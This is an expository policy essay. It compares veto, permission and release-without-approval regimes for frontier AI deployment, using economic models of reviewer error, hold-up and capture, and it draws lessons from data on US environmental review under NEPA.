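# Veto points and permission regimes in governing the deployment of frontier AI

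## Three ways to decide whether an AI model may be released

A government can regulate the release of a powerful AI model in one of three ways. It can let the developer release the model but give a public body the power to stop the release. It can forbid release until a named authority has approved the model, as most countries do with new medicines. Or it can claim neither power and instead require the developer to publish safety plans, report accidents and pay for harm.

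A *veto point* is a body whose objection is enough to stop or suspend a release, or a stage at which such an objection can be made. A *permission regime* makes release unlawful until a named authority approves it. *Release without approval* lets the developer decide when to release the model, subject at most to duties to publish, report or pay damages.

The choice between these designs became a practical one in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House began to consider government review of models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. By mid-June the president had signed an order for voluntary review, and the government had used export controls to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic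 model, Fable.

### Which models, and what counts as release

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so American legislators usually go by the amount of computing used in training. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

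That threshold already misses some models at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less computing than that, including some that advanced the frontier. One reader, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. Under the bill, the Commerce Department official in charge could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so the gap would last until Congress amended the law.

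Other rules are based on the model itself. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of what they can do in cyber operations. CSIS notes that the European Union has a lower computing threshold than the American bills and can also designate a smaller model directly.

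*Deployment*, or release, means making a model available to users outside the team that built it. *Internal use* means use inside the company. Statutes tend to count only release outside the company as deployment. The FRONTIER Act defines deploying as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and California's SB 53 has nearly the same wording in the codified text that CounselStack hosts. The House bill excludes giving a model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing.

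A rule that covers only deployment lets a developer use an unreleased model for its own research indefinitely. The emergency power in the House bill also covers development and internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

### The default outcome and the number of possible objectors

Debates about AI licensing often conflate two features. One is the *default outcome*, meaning what happens to a deployment if no authority acts. The other is the number of bodies that can each stop it by objecting. Either can change without the other, which gives four combinations.

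| If no authority acts | One body can stop it | Several bodies can each stop it |
|---|---|---|
| It goes ahead | A pupil joins the school trip unless a parent returns the opt-out form | A couple may marry after the reading of the banns unless someone in the congregation shows a legal bar |
| It stays blocked | A learner may not drive alone until the licensing authority issues a licence | The owners of a shared house cannot sell it until every one of them signs |

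Release without approval falls outside the table, because the number of bodies that can stop the release is zero.

The default determines what happens when an agency does not respond. For example, an agency may have too few staff to examine a new model. If releases go ahead by default, the agency misses its chance to object and the model comes out. If releases are blocked by default, the agency holds the model back without ever giving a reason. The number of parties that can object determines how many separate judgements a release has to pass.

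A permission regime can therefore contain many veto points, which can cause long delays and raise costs, as they did in the dredging of Oakland Harbor in California. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama describes the case in The American Interest's *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (2013), drawing on the legal scholar Robert Kagan. In the 1970s the Port of Oakland planned to deepen the harbour for a new class of container ship. The plan needed approval from the Army Corps of Engineers, the Environmental Protection Agency, the federal wildlife and marine fisheries services, and the corresponding Californian agencies. Opponents challenged one scheme after another for disposing of the toxic material, and the Environmental Protection Agency responded to the lawsuits by becoming passive. This lengthened the delay because the port needed the agency's approval, whereas it would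 not have held up the project if the default had been to go ahead. The final plan came in 1994, at many times the originally estimated cost.

Legislators can also write a permission regime with *deemed approval*, under which the developer must apply and wait, but approval takes effect automatically if the authority does not object by a deadline. The authority still formally approves every product, but in practice it is in the same position as a body with a veto, because it has to find a reason to object before the deadline.

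Labels are a poor guide to these differences. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal that would prohibit deployment unless the developer takes part in a federal evaluation programme and hands over, on request, its code, training data and model weights (the numerical parameters a model acquires in training). This comes close to a permission regime, but a developer that complied could lawfully release its model without an official's approval. Participation is voluntary under the June executive order, although the order resembles review before release because developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. A developer that declines can release on schedule, and the order expressly disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

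### Proof, timing and appeal

Regimes with the same default and the same number of objectors can still work very differently, depending first on who bears the burden of proof. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying a process under which models with significant security implications would reach the public "after they've been proven safe" (quoted by CSIS). That would have put the burden on the developer. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act puts it on the government. The Secretary of Commerce would need to find in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, although a provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination. The burden of proof matters mainly when tests are inconclusive, because the side that bears it then loses.

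Timing also matters. Before release, officials have only test results and the developer's account to go on. Afterwards they can see what people do with the model, but customers have come to rely on it, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies. *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a bill that would apply after release, letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) covers a draft by Senate negotiators who wanted a power over release itself. A power to block can accompany either default, so the phrase alone is not enough to tell whether a developer would have to wait for an answer.

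A developer may be able to appeal a refusal in court or to a more senior official. The speed of the appeal matters as much as the right to one, because an appeal that takes longer than the order would help the company little. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, provisional emergency orders under the House bill could lapse after about 45 days, final orders would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed, and courts would have to move cases fast.

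Access to the courts has the opposite effect when it extends to outsiders, because a neighbour or competitor who challenges an approval creates an obstacle, while a refused applicant who sues is trying to remove one. According to Fukuyama's essay, Congress widened the right to sue in the decades after the civil rights movement, and as a result private enforcement cases across all fields rose from fewer than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to more than 22,000 by the late 1990s. He also acknowledges that litigation gave power to groups that government had shut out, beginning with African Americans.

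### Where the terms come from

Political scientists developed the language of vetoes to explain why some governments can pass laws that others cannot. Ellen Immergut's *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (1990) compared health policy in Sweden, France and Switzerland. In 1929 all three governments only subsidised voluntary insurance. By 1970 Sweden had national health insurance, fee controls and salaried hospital doctors. France had national health insurance and fee controls, while Swiss politicians had repeatedly failed to enact national insurance.

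Doctors in all three countries objected, but the usual measures of professional strength would have predicted the wrong outcome. Swedish doctors were the scarcest, with 1,120 inhabitants per doctor in 1959 against 710 in Switzerland, and well over 90 per cent of them belonged to a single association. Yet they were the least successful lobby of the three. Immergut explains this by the chain of decisions that a proposal has to pass. A Swedish government with a secure majority could act without fear of parliament. In France, unstable majorities let opponents block bills in parliament. Swiss opponents could force a referendum on a law that parliament had already passed. Immergut concluded that veto points exist within political systems, and that a pressure group's power depends on whether it can reach one.

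George Tsebelis shifted attention from the places where a decision can be blocked to the actors who can block it. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a *veto player* as an individual or collective actor that must agree before the status quo can change. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally. Adding a second agency that always agrees with the first therefore makes change little harder.

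His definition also implies that the default determines whether requiring more departments to agree makes release harder or easier. Under a permission regime, the status quo is a model that stays inside the company, so every department whose approval the developer needs is a veto player against release. Where developers may release freely, the change that needs agreement is an order to stop. If three departments must all sign that order, any one of them can protect the release by refusing to sign.

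Fukuyama's "vetocracy" is a critical term, unlike the older ones. It means a system of checks and balances that makes it extremely difficult for electoral majorities to decide anything. He contrasts this with Britain, where the Commons usually accepts or rejects the whole national budget in one vote within a week or two. He complains that Americans distrust their agencies and hand the work to courts and legislators, which makes the result slower and less coherent, but he does not conclude that government should regulate less. AEI's *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress* argues that he applied the word too narrowly, because agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration have the same problem. It also distinguishes vetocracy, the many points at which somebody can halt a beneficial project, from red tape. In its view, rules about how a company must behave should be judged on their merits.

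### Five ways the decision can go wrong

Environmental review, drug approval, export licensing and the AI regimes of 2025 and 2026 differ in almost every detail, but they can all fail in the same five ways, so each should be tested for those failures.

A regulator can let a dangerous product through (a *false approval*) or stop or delay one that was safe enough (a *false refusal*). It could avoid every false approval by refusing everything, or every false refusal by approving everything. Between those extremes, the number of reviewers shifts the balance between the two errors, and formal models specify exactly how.

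Both errors depend on a standard of "safe enough", and choosing that standard is a political decision. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage, and its test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. According to a CSIS comparison, the European regime also counts disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. Approving a release could therefore be correct under the American standard but a mistake under the European one.

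*Paralysis* is delay or refusal that comes from the process itself and is out of proportion to the danger found. It can occur even when no one has judged the product unsafe. In Oakland the dredged material was toxic, so some delay was reasonable while the agencies examined the hazard. But settling on a plan took roughly two decades, which was too long.

The number of veto points does not reliably predict whether reforms will be blocked. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021) compares health reforms in Slovakia between 2002 and 2004 with reforms in Hungary between 2006 and 2008. The Slovak opposition had more opportunities to block reform, yet the government passed radical changes fairly smoothly. The Hungarian government failed even though its opposition had very few such opportunities. The study attributes the difference to how settled relations were among parties and between parties and voters,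 which affected whether an opposition could use its veto points. Similarly, an agency with the legal power to object to an AI model's release may lack the staff, evidence or political backing to do so.

*Capture* is the consistent shifting of public decisions away from the public purpose and towards the interest of a firm, group or politician. Lobbyists can achieve it without changing a statute; Fukuyama observes that they often lobby the agencies that apply the law, with little political scrutiny. Having fewer veto points does not help much. In Sweden, where the executive could decide alone, Immergut found that bargaining moved inside the executive and favoured the groups with access there. If a single office licensed AI, every developer, rival and politician with a stake in the outcome would likewise have to press its case there.

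Dividing the power among more parties creates a different problem, which economists know from ordinary bargaining. A review of Tsebelis's later book, on the Independent Institute's website, points out that when a deal needs everyone's consent, each party holds an implicit veto, much as a homeowner can decline to sell. The owner of the last house on a building site can demand a price unrelated to the house's value. In public decisions, *hold-up* means using a veto in the same way, to extract a payment or concession unrelated to the model's danger.

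## How the number of reviewers changes the mistakes

When a regulator adds reviewers, one kind of mistake usually becomes rarer and the other more common. Which one becomes rarer depends on how many reviewers must agree. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, worked this out for organisations that choose among investment projects. They assumed that everyone who judges projects sometimes rejects good ones and accepts bad ones, and asked how the arrangement of the judges changes the organisation's mistakes.

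They compared *hierarchies* with *polyarchies*. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau examines every project and forwards those it approves to a higher bureau, so a project goes ahead only if both approve. In a polyarchy, two firms decide independently, and a project that one firm rejects can go to the other, so one approval is enough.

Suppose each reviewer passes a given project with probability p, and the reviewers make their errors independently. In the hierarchy the project gets past both bureaus with probability p². In the polyarchy it gets past the first firm with probability p. If that firm rejects it, which happens with probability 1 − p, the other firm passes it with probability p, so the total is p + (1 − p)p. The same steps work for any number of reviewers n:

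- If all must approve, the project passes with probability pⁿ.
- If one approval is enough, it passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, because it fails only when all n reject it.

A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones, wherever one draws the line between them. A hierarchy does better when accepting a bad project does more harm than rejecting a good one, and a polyarchy does better when the reverse is true.

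### Three reviewers in a worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer passes a safe AI model with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.3. A regulator could employ one such reviewer, or employ three and require approval from all of them, a majority or only one. The last two columns show the number of mistakes among 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous.

| Rule | Chance a safe model passes | Chance a dangerous model passes | False refusals | False approvals |
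|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.900 | 0.300 | 95 | 15 |
| All three must approve | 0.729 | 0.027 | 257.45 | 1.35 |
| Two of three must approve | 0.972 | 0.216 | 26.6 | 10.8 |
| Any one of three may approve | 0.999 | 0.657 | 0.95 | 32.85 |

Requiring three reviewers to approve a model instead of one prevents 15 − 1.35 = 13.65 false approvals. It also adds 257.45 − 95 = 162.45 false refusals, or 11.9 for each false approval prevented. The regulator should therefore prefer unanimity to a single reviewer only if a false approval does more than about 12 times as much harm as a false refusal. This ratio falls sharply as the share of dangerous models rises, from 62 if 1 per cent are dangerous to 2.5 if 20 per cent are.

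But a majority of three makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single reviewer, so unanimity should be compared with a majority instead. Sah and Stiglitz's treatment of mixed reviews gives a way to do this. When all the reviewers agree, every rule gives the same answer, so only disputed models matter. Unanimity and a majority differ over the models that two reviewers pass and one rejects. Among the 1,000 models, about 231 safe ones and 9 dangerous ones get that result, or 24 safe models for each dangerous one. Unanimity is therefore better than a majority only if a false approval does more than 24 times as much harm as a false refusal. By the same method, a single approval should suffice only if a false approval does less than 1.2 times as much harm as a false refusal.

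A regulator that fears a catastrophe might readily accept a ratio of 24 if a false refusal means a few months of lost sales. The ratio is harder to defend if few false approvals lead to harm, or if the blocked model would also have helped defenders, for example by finding software vulnerabilities.

Majority voting works well in this example because each reviewer is right more often than not, both about safe models and about dangerous ones. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about group judgement, depends on the same condition. If each reviewer instead passed 60 per cent of dangerous models, a majority vote would pass 65 per cent, more than a single reviewer would. Requiring unanimity would pass 22 per cent. So if tests miss a dangerous capability more often than they find it, a regulator cannot rely on a majority vote to correct the errors.

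A majority can also go wrong when the reviewers look for different hazards. Suppose one agency tests whether a model can help make biological weapons and two others test whether it can help carry out cyberattacks. The two cyber agencies could outvote the only agency with evidence of a biological danger. The only agency that understands a hazard therefore has a better claim to a veto than one of several agencies that check for the same hazard.

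Each extra evaluation also takes time and money. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) took this into account when they extended the analysis to committees and asked how large they should be and how much consensus they should require. If the three reviewers in the example work one after another and stop once they know the outcome, unanimity takes 2,644 examinations per 1,000 models, because most models are safe and go through all three reviewers, compared with 1,164 under a single-approval rule.

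### When a reviewer gives no answer

If every reviewer reaches a verdict, the errors are the same whether the default is to approve or to block. Sah and Stiglitz showed that, if coordination is free, letting a project go ahead unless any one unit vetoes it gives the same results as requiring every unit to approve it. Three agencies that must each approve a model would therefore let through the same models as three agencies that can each veto it.

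The two rules give different results when agencies fail to answer. Suppose each of the three agencies leaves one review in five unfinished, whether the model is safe or dangerous. If release needs all three approvals, a safe model passes with probability (0.8 × 0.9)³, or 37 per cent, and a dangerous one passes 1.4 per cent of the time. If release goes ahead unless an agency objects, safe models pass 78 per cent of the time and dangerous ones 8.5 per cent.

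The permission regime therefore blocks well over half of the safe models, many of them only because a review went unfinished. The veto regime lets through about three times as many dangerous models as it would if the agencies finished every review.

### Reviewers who share evidence or rely on each other

All of these figures depend on reviewers making independent errors, an assumption that Sah and Stiglitz state in a footnote. If three agencies read the same test report and draw the same conclusion, they amount to one reviewer and pass 90 per cent of safe models and 30 per cent of dangerous ones under any voting rule.

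Partial overlap does nearly as much harm. Suppose the agencies all follow one shared test for half of the models and judge the other half independently. If approval must be unanimous, 16 per cent of dangerous models pass, compared with 2.7 per cent when the agencies are fully independent. Increasing the number of agencies to ten lowers that share only to 15 per cent, but it also cuts the share of safe models that pass from 81 to 62 per cent. Almost all the dangerous models that still pass are ones the shared test missed, and another agency relying on the same result would not catch them. A regulator that wants fewer false approvals should therefore add a different test before it adds another agency.

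Reviewers also adjust to each other. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a bureau sets a lower bar when it knows another bureau will recheck its approvals. A firm in a polyarchy sets a higher bar because nobody will recheck its approvals and because the other firm has already rejected some of the projects it receives. Sah and Stiglitz warn that once reviewers adapt, a hierarchy may no longer reject more bad projects than a polyarchy.

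Some leniency is sensible. If each of three reviewers relaxed until they passed 97 per cent of safe models and half of the dangerous ones, a unanimity rule would pass 91 per cent of the safe models and 12.5 per cent of the dangerous ones, which is better than one strict reviewer on both counts. If they relaxed until each passed 80 per cent of dangerous models, all three would pass 51 per cent of them, a worse result than one careful reviewer would achieve.

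In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) identified a problem with juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if every other juror votes to convict. A juror who considers this may infer that the other eleven found the evidence strong, and may vote to convict despite private doubts. In their model, unanimity can produce a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

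The same reasoning applies when every reviewer must approve a release. Suppose one of the three reviewers in the example has a test result suggesting that a model is dangerous. Her objection matters only if both of her colleagues approve. If they vote according to their own results, there are 24 safe models for each dangerous one among those that they approve and her test flags, as the comparison with a majority showed. The chance of danger is then about 4 per cent, lower than the 5 per cent for an untested model. If she thinks a false approval is ten times as bad as a false refusal, she should approve.

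Her colleagues can reason in the same way, which makes their approvals less informative. If all three weigh the two kinds of mistake at ten to one, in equilibrium each approves about a quarter of the models that failed their own test. Dangerous models then pass 11 per cent of the time instead of 2.7 per cent. With ten such reviewers, 19 per cent pass, although ten reviewers who reported their own results would let through almost none.

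*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) replies to *Convicting the Innocent* by adding either limited communication among jurors or the possibility of a mistrial to the earlier models. It identifies conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. When jurors vote honestly in this way, unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule. Both additions seem realistic for regulators, since agencies can compare results and a developer can often reapply after they refuse its model.

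Discussion helps only if reviewers reveal what they know. In *Judging the Jury Vote*, Chen (2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. Strategic approval should therefore be least common among agencies that have similar goals and exchange the results of separate tests, and most common where each agency sees only the others' signatures.

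### When many people can act alone

The formula for a single approval also describes a world without any regulator, in which several developers could each release much the same model. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagined N agents who all care about the common good and who each estimate the value of an initiative with a random error. Any of them can act alone, so the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. If the initiative is harmful, and each agent has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that somebody goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

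The effect is large even in small groups. In one illustration, the true value of acting is −1 and the agents' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so each agent has a 16 per cent chance of getting the sign wrong. With four agents, the chance that at least one of them acts is about half, even though none of them is selfish or reckless.

The reverse happens when each member of a group can spoil an initiative, because the most fearful member then decides. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, sometimes out of sincere disagreement about the common good. In the AI example, where each reviewer wrongly objects to 10 per cent of safe models, ten independent reviewers with vetoes would block 65 per cent of them.

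One remedy is for agents to discount their own judgement by asking what the initiative is probably worth if everyone else has judged it less favourably. Under the paper's assumptions, each of two agents should act only when its own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only when its estimate exceeds 1. A majority vote is simpler and comes close to the best possible result in the paper's calculations. Agents can also defer to the law, but this works badly across borders, because the country with the most favourable view of an initiative is the most likely to permit it. A national veto over AI models would have the same weakness if capable developers worked in several countries.

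Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support conformity. Mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress, and most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have opposed his leak of the Pentagon Papers, which exposed the state of the Vietnam War. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes up this concession. Bostrom and colleagues explain the historical record by saying that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars of past ages were often too deferential for other reasons, so a bias towards acting alone did some good. That defence of unilateral action seems weaker for commercial AI, where competition for customers already gives developers a reason to release early.

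### What the holder of a permit can charge

The reviewers discussed so far all want the right outcome. Officials who engage in hold-up want a concession instead, and the number of these officials affects how much an applicant must concede. *Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) illustrates this with a car park beside a village, where a driver needs a green permit from one seller and a red permit from another.

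Let Q be the number of cars and P the total price of the two permits, with linear demand P = a − bQ. If parking were free, Q₀ = a/b cars would park. If the green seller charges P₁ and the red seller charges P₂, the green seller earns P₁(a − P₁ − P₂)/b, which is highest when P₁ = (a − P₂)/2. The red seller faces the same problem, so each charges a/3. Each driver then pays 2a/3, and the number of cars falls to a third of Q₀. A single owner would charge a/2, and the number of cars would be half of Q₀. With n sellers, each charges a/(n + 1) and the number of cars falls to Q₀/(n + 1).

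The total price rises because a seller who raises her price drives away customers who would also have paid the others, and she ignores their loss. The sellers lose too, since two together earn only eight ninths of what a single owner would. If developers would release 60 models if permission were free, one official charging the most profitable price would reduce the number to 30, two independent officials to 20, and five to 10.

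Economists call this underuse of a resource with too many owners an *anticommons*. Buchanan and Yoon took the idea from the legal scholar Michael Heller, who noticed that many Moscow buildings stood empty in the 1990s while traders crowded into kiosks on the street. Anyone who wanted to use a building needed the consent of several parties.

Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, applied similar reasoning to bribes. An applicant who needs permits from several agencies, each setting its own bribe, pays more in total than a single coordinated authority would demand. They concluded that weak governments, which do not control their agencies, have very high corruption. Officials who profit from permits also have a reason to require more of them. *Does Grease Money Speed Wheels Commerce* credits Shleifer and Vishny with the point that corrupt officials may use the regulatory burden itself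 to extract bribes.

An official could ask an AI company for concessions other than money, such as opening an office in a particular district, giving the government special access or dropping a public criticism. The model fits best when the official can refuse without giving a reason and gains personally from the concession. Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that many officials do not seek payments and can refuse a permit only for cause. They add that a true zealot may be indifferent to any offer, in which case the project stops.

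A government can reduce hold-up by giving one senior official the power to overrule the agencies. It could also let any of several offices issue the permit, so that a developer facing an unreasonable demand could go elsewhere, but this competition between offices would weaken the check on danger. In the worked example, accepting any one of three approvals let through 66 per cent of dangerous models.

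### Why divided authority can resist capture

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, gave an argument for dividing authority. The regulators in their model are not benevolent and may collude with the firm they oversee. Splitting the tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators can reduce each one's discretion to collude. Intuitively, a regulator who knows only part of what a firm wants to hide has less to offer the firm in a collusive deal. The result holds when the regulators make collusive offers that the firm would accept whatever its private characteristics.

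This is consistent with the anticommons result because the officials are selling different things. In Buchanan and Yoon's model, they charge for permission to do something harmless, whereas Laffont and Martimort's regulators favour the firm at the public's expense. Extra reviewers help when the main danger is a developer buying approval, but make matters worse when officials can profit from refusing.

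In the three-reviewer example, the effect of a captured reviewer depends on the voting rule. Suppose a developer has captured one reviewer, who now approves everything it submits. A dangerous model still passes only 9 per cent of the time under unanimity, because both honest reviewers must also approve it. It passes 51 per cent of the time under a majority rule and every time if a single approval is enough. Suppose instead that a rival company has captured the reviewer, who objects to everything the developer submits. Unanimity then blocks every safe model, while a majority rule still passes 81 per cent of them and the single-approval rule 99 per cent.

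Dividing authority among reviewers protects a decision from capture only if no one can gain influence over all of them at once. If one politician appoints and can dismiss the heads of three agencies, anyone who wins over that politician may control all three votes. Loyalty to the same person can lead all the reviewers to make the same mistake, just as relying on the same test can.

### Predictions that real regimes can test

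The models make several predictions about environmental review, drug approval, export licensing and the newer AI regimes:

- Adding an agency that relies on evidence the others already have should lengthen delays without catching many more dangerous products. An agency with its own test, or with knowledge of a different hazard, should catch more.
- When staff are short, permission regimes should build up backlogs, and regimes that allow release unless someone objects should miss dangers.
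- Early reviewers should become more lenient after a government adds a later check, especially if they cannot see how the later reviewers reach their decisions.
- Demands unrelated to safety should grow with the number of bodies that can refuse without giving a reason. They should shrink where refusals need evidence or where a senior official can settle disputes.
- Developers should have most influence where they need to win over only one office. Rivals and outside opponents should have most influence where a single objection is enough to stop a product.
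- Where nobody can stop a release, the developer most confident of a model's safety should set the pace, and a veto in one country should have little effect on developers elsewhere.

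## Environmental review: many parties who can delay a project

American environmental review provides one of the longest records of what happens when a single objector can delay someone else's project. It rests on the *National Environmental Policy Act* (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. The act requires every federal agency to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. The action is often a permit that a private company needs for a pipeline, a mine or a wind farm, so the agency must study the effects of private projects too.

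### From exclusion to lawsuit

The agency first decides how much study a project needs. Most projects fall under a *categorical exclusion*, which covers types of action that normally have no significant effect on the environment, such as routine road repairs. If no exclusion applies and the agency is unsure whether the effects will be significant, it writes an *environmental assessment*. The assessment leads either to a finding of no significant impact or to the full study, an *environmental impact statement*.

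For a full environmental impact statement, the agency publishes a notice of intent and then a draft, which compares the project with alternatives, including not building it. Members of the public comment on the draft, and the agency responds to them in the final version. It then signs a record of decision, which sets out whether the project may go ahead and on what terms. Opponents who think the statement is inadequate can sue.

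About 99 per cent of reviews are exclusions or assessments rather than full statements, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. The Council has no government-wide figures on how long the shorter reviews take, but assessments that the Department of Transportation began and finished between 2021 and 2023 took 9.6 months on average.

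### How a duty to study can stop a project

NEPA does not forbid harm, so an agency can find that a mine would destroy a wetland, record this and approve the mine, unless another law prevents it. The Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains that finishing a review does not itself approve or reject a project. Separate laws generally govern that decision, but the agency may be unable to issue a permit until it has finished the review.

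The default outcome changes when the agency issues a permit. Until then, the project is blocked while the agency studies it, as in any permission regime. Afterward, the developer may build unless a court intervenes. Until December 2026, outsiders could challenge the study in court, and a court that found it inadequate could cancel the permit or halt construction while the agency corrected its work.

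An opponent can also stop a project with a lawsuit it eventually loses, if the case takes long enough. Suppose a developer expects a solar farm to earn a profit worth $50 million on the day construction starts. Until then it pays $10 million a year to keep its land, its staff and its place in the queue for a grid connection. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, a wait of 15 months reduces the project's value to about $33 million, and a wait of 3.9 years reduces it to about $3 million. With the longer wait, even a small risk of losing in court would make the developer give up.

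The same figures show how delay leads to hold-up. A developer facing the longer wait would gain by paying its opponent up to about $47 million to drop the suit, even if the developer were certain to win. That amount depends on how long the case would last and hardly at all on how much damage the solar farm would do.

### How long the reviews take

The Council's figures cover 1,903 statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2024, and measure the time from the notice of intent to the final statement. The median fell from 3.5 years in 2013–2016 to 3.1 years in 2017–2020 and 2.4 years in 2021–2024. For 2024 alone it was 2.2 years. Agencies finished 41 per cent of that year's statements within two years, compared with 24 per cent in 2019.

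A few reviews take far longer than the median. Fifteen of the 1,903 took between 13 and 14 years. In 2021–2024 the median time from notice to decision was 2.5 years, but the mean was 3.8. The Council prefers the median because it describes a typical review, but the mean also matters to investors, who have to consider the risk of a very long review.

These figures do not measure how long NEPA itself holds up a project. The Council included pauses that an applicant, Congress or a local dispute may have caused, but left out statements that agencies withdrew and reviews still under way. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends the law, argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay over a project's whole life. It cites a 2011 Congressional Research Service report that found little data to show that NEPA played a significant part. The lack of data is weak support for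 this argument, because NEPA could have caused long delays that nobody recorded.

The median environmental impact statement reached 490 pages in 2016 and fell to 312 in 2019, against a historical median of 397, according to the R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank in Washington. The institute warns that shorter documents could do as much harm as good, because agencies that spend longer on their studies tend to do better in court. Agencies with short timelines, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to be sued. But the Forest Service also approves logging, which attracts opponents however long the study takes, so haste may explain only part of the difference.

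Fear of litigation gives officials a reason to write longer reviews than decision-makers need. Some developers may also want longer reviews. The 2026 permitting bill included a provision letting a project's sponsor request a full environmental impact statement where the agency would have written only an environmental assessment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). A sponsor is unlikely to request the slower process unless it expects the result to be easier to defend in court.

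### How often opponents sue and how often they win

Most reviews never reach a court, but those for large projects often do. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, a 2025 study from the research institute Resources for the Future, followed solar and wind projects that had completed full impact statements. Opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects. They filed almost all the suits after the agency's decision. The courts usually sided with the agency, and most cases went on to appeal.

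Challenged projects in that study took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for unchallenged ones, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Lawsuits probably account for some of the 15-month gap, but opponents are more likely to challenge large or contentious projects, which might have been slower anyway.

The most widely quoted numbers come from *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, a 2024 study by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants to reform the law. It covers 387 appeals cases from 2013 to 2022, of which agencies won about 80 per cent. The appeals ended an average of 4.2 years after each project's environmental study was published. For energy projects alone, Joule Post reports that agencies won 71 per cent of challenges and that litigation delayed the projects by an average of 3.9 years.

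That average is better read as an upper limit. Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA*, a post on an environmental law blog, objects that appeals are the second stage of litigation and that many suits end in a district court. Cases that reach an appeal last longer than those that stop earlier. The interval also includes the months before anyone sued, and a developer whose permit remains valid can sometimes continue the project during the case.

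The Breakthrough Institute expanded its sample to more than 1,400 cases, including district court cases, for *The Procedural Hangover*, and acknowledged that the records were still incomplete. Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) credits the report for admitting the gaps but criticizes it for ignoring them in its recommendations.

The share of cases that agencies win is better established, because separate counts agree. A professional association, NAEP, found 32 appeals rulings on NEPA in 2025. Agencies won 22 outright, lost 3 and had a mixed result in 6.

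Reformers and defenders interpret the same win rate differently. If agencies win four cases in five, opponents delay four adequate studies for each inadequate one they expose. The Breakthrough Institute concludes that litigation seldom changes a review. But the possibility of a suit may have made agencies more careful beforehand, and a count of rulings cannot show how often. A ruling against the agency means that its study was poor, not that the project was dangerous, and the agency may reach the same decision after correcting the study. We can therefore learn much more from the litigation record about paralysis than about false approvals.

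### What the delay buys

Defenders of NEPA point to projects that officials changed or dropped before a court became involved. James Watkins, energy secretary under the first President Bush, told Congress in 1992 that he thanked God for NEPA. His department had been under pressure to choose a technology for producing nuclear weapons material. He thought the choice would have been wrong for the country, and the review gave the department time to avoid it.

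Stories like this show that review can improve a decision, but not how often it does. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that agencies had little information on either the costs or the benefits of their NEPA studies. Officials described mostly qualitative benefits, such as transparency and finding design problems early. A convincing test would compare similar projects with and without a full review, but such pairs are hard to find because agencies give the fullest review to the projects they expect to do the most harm.

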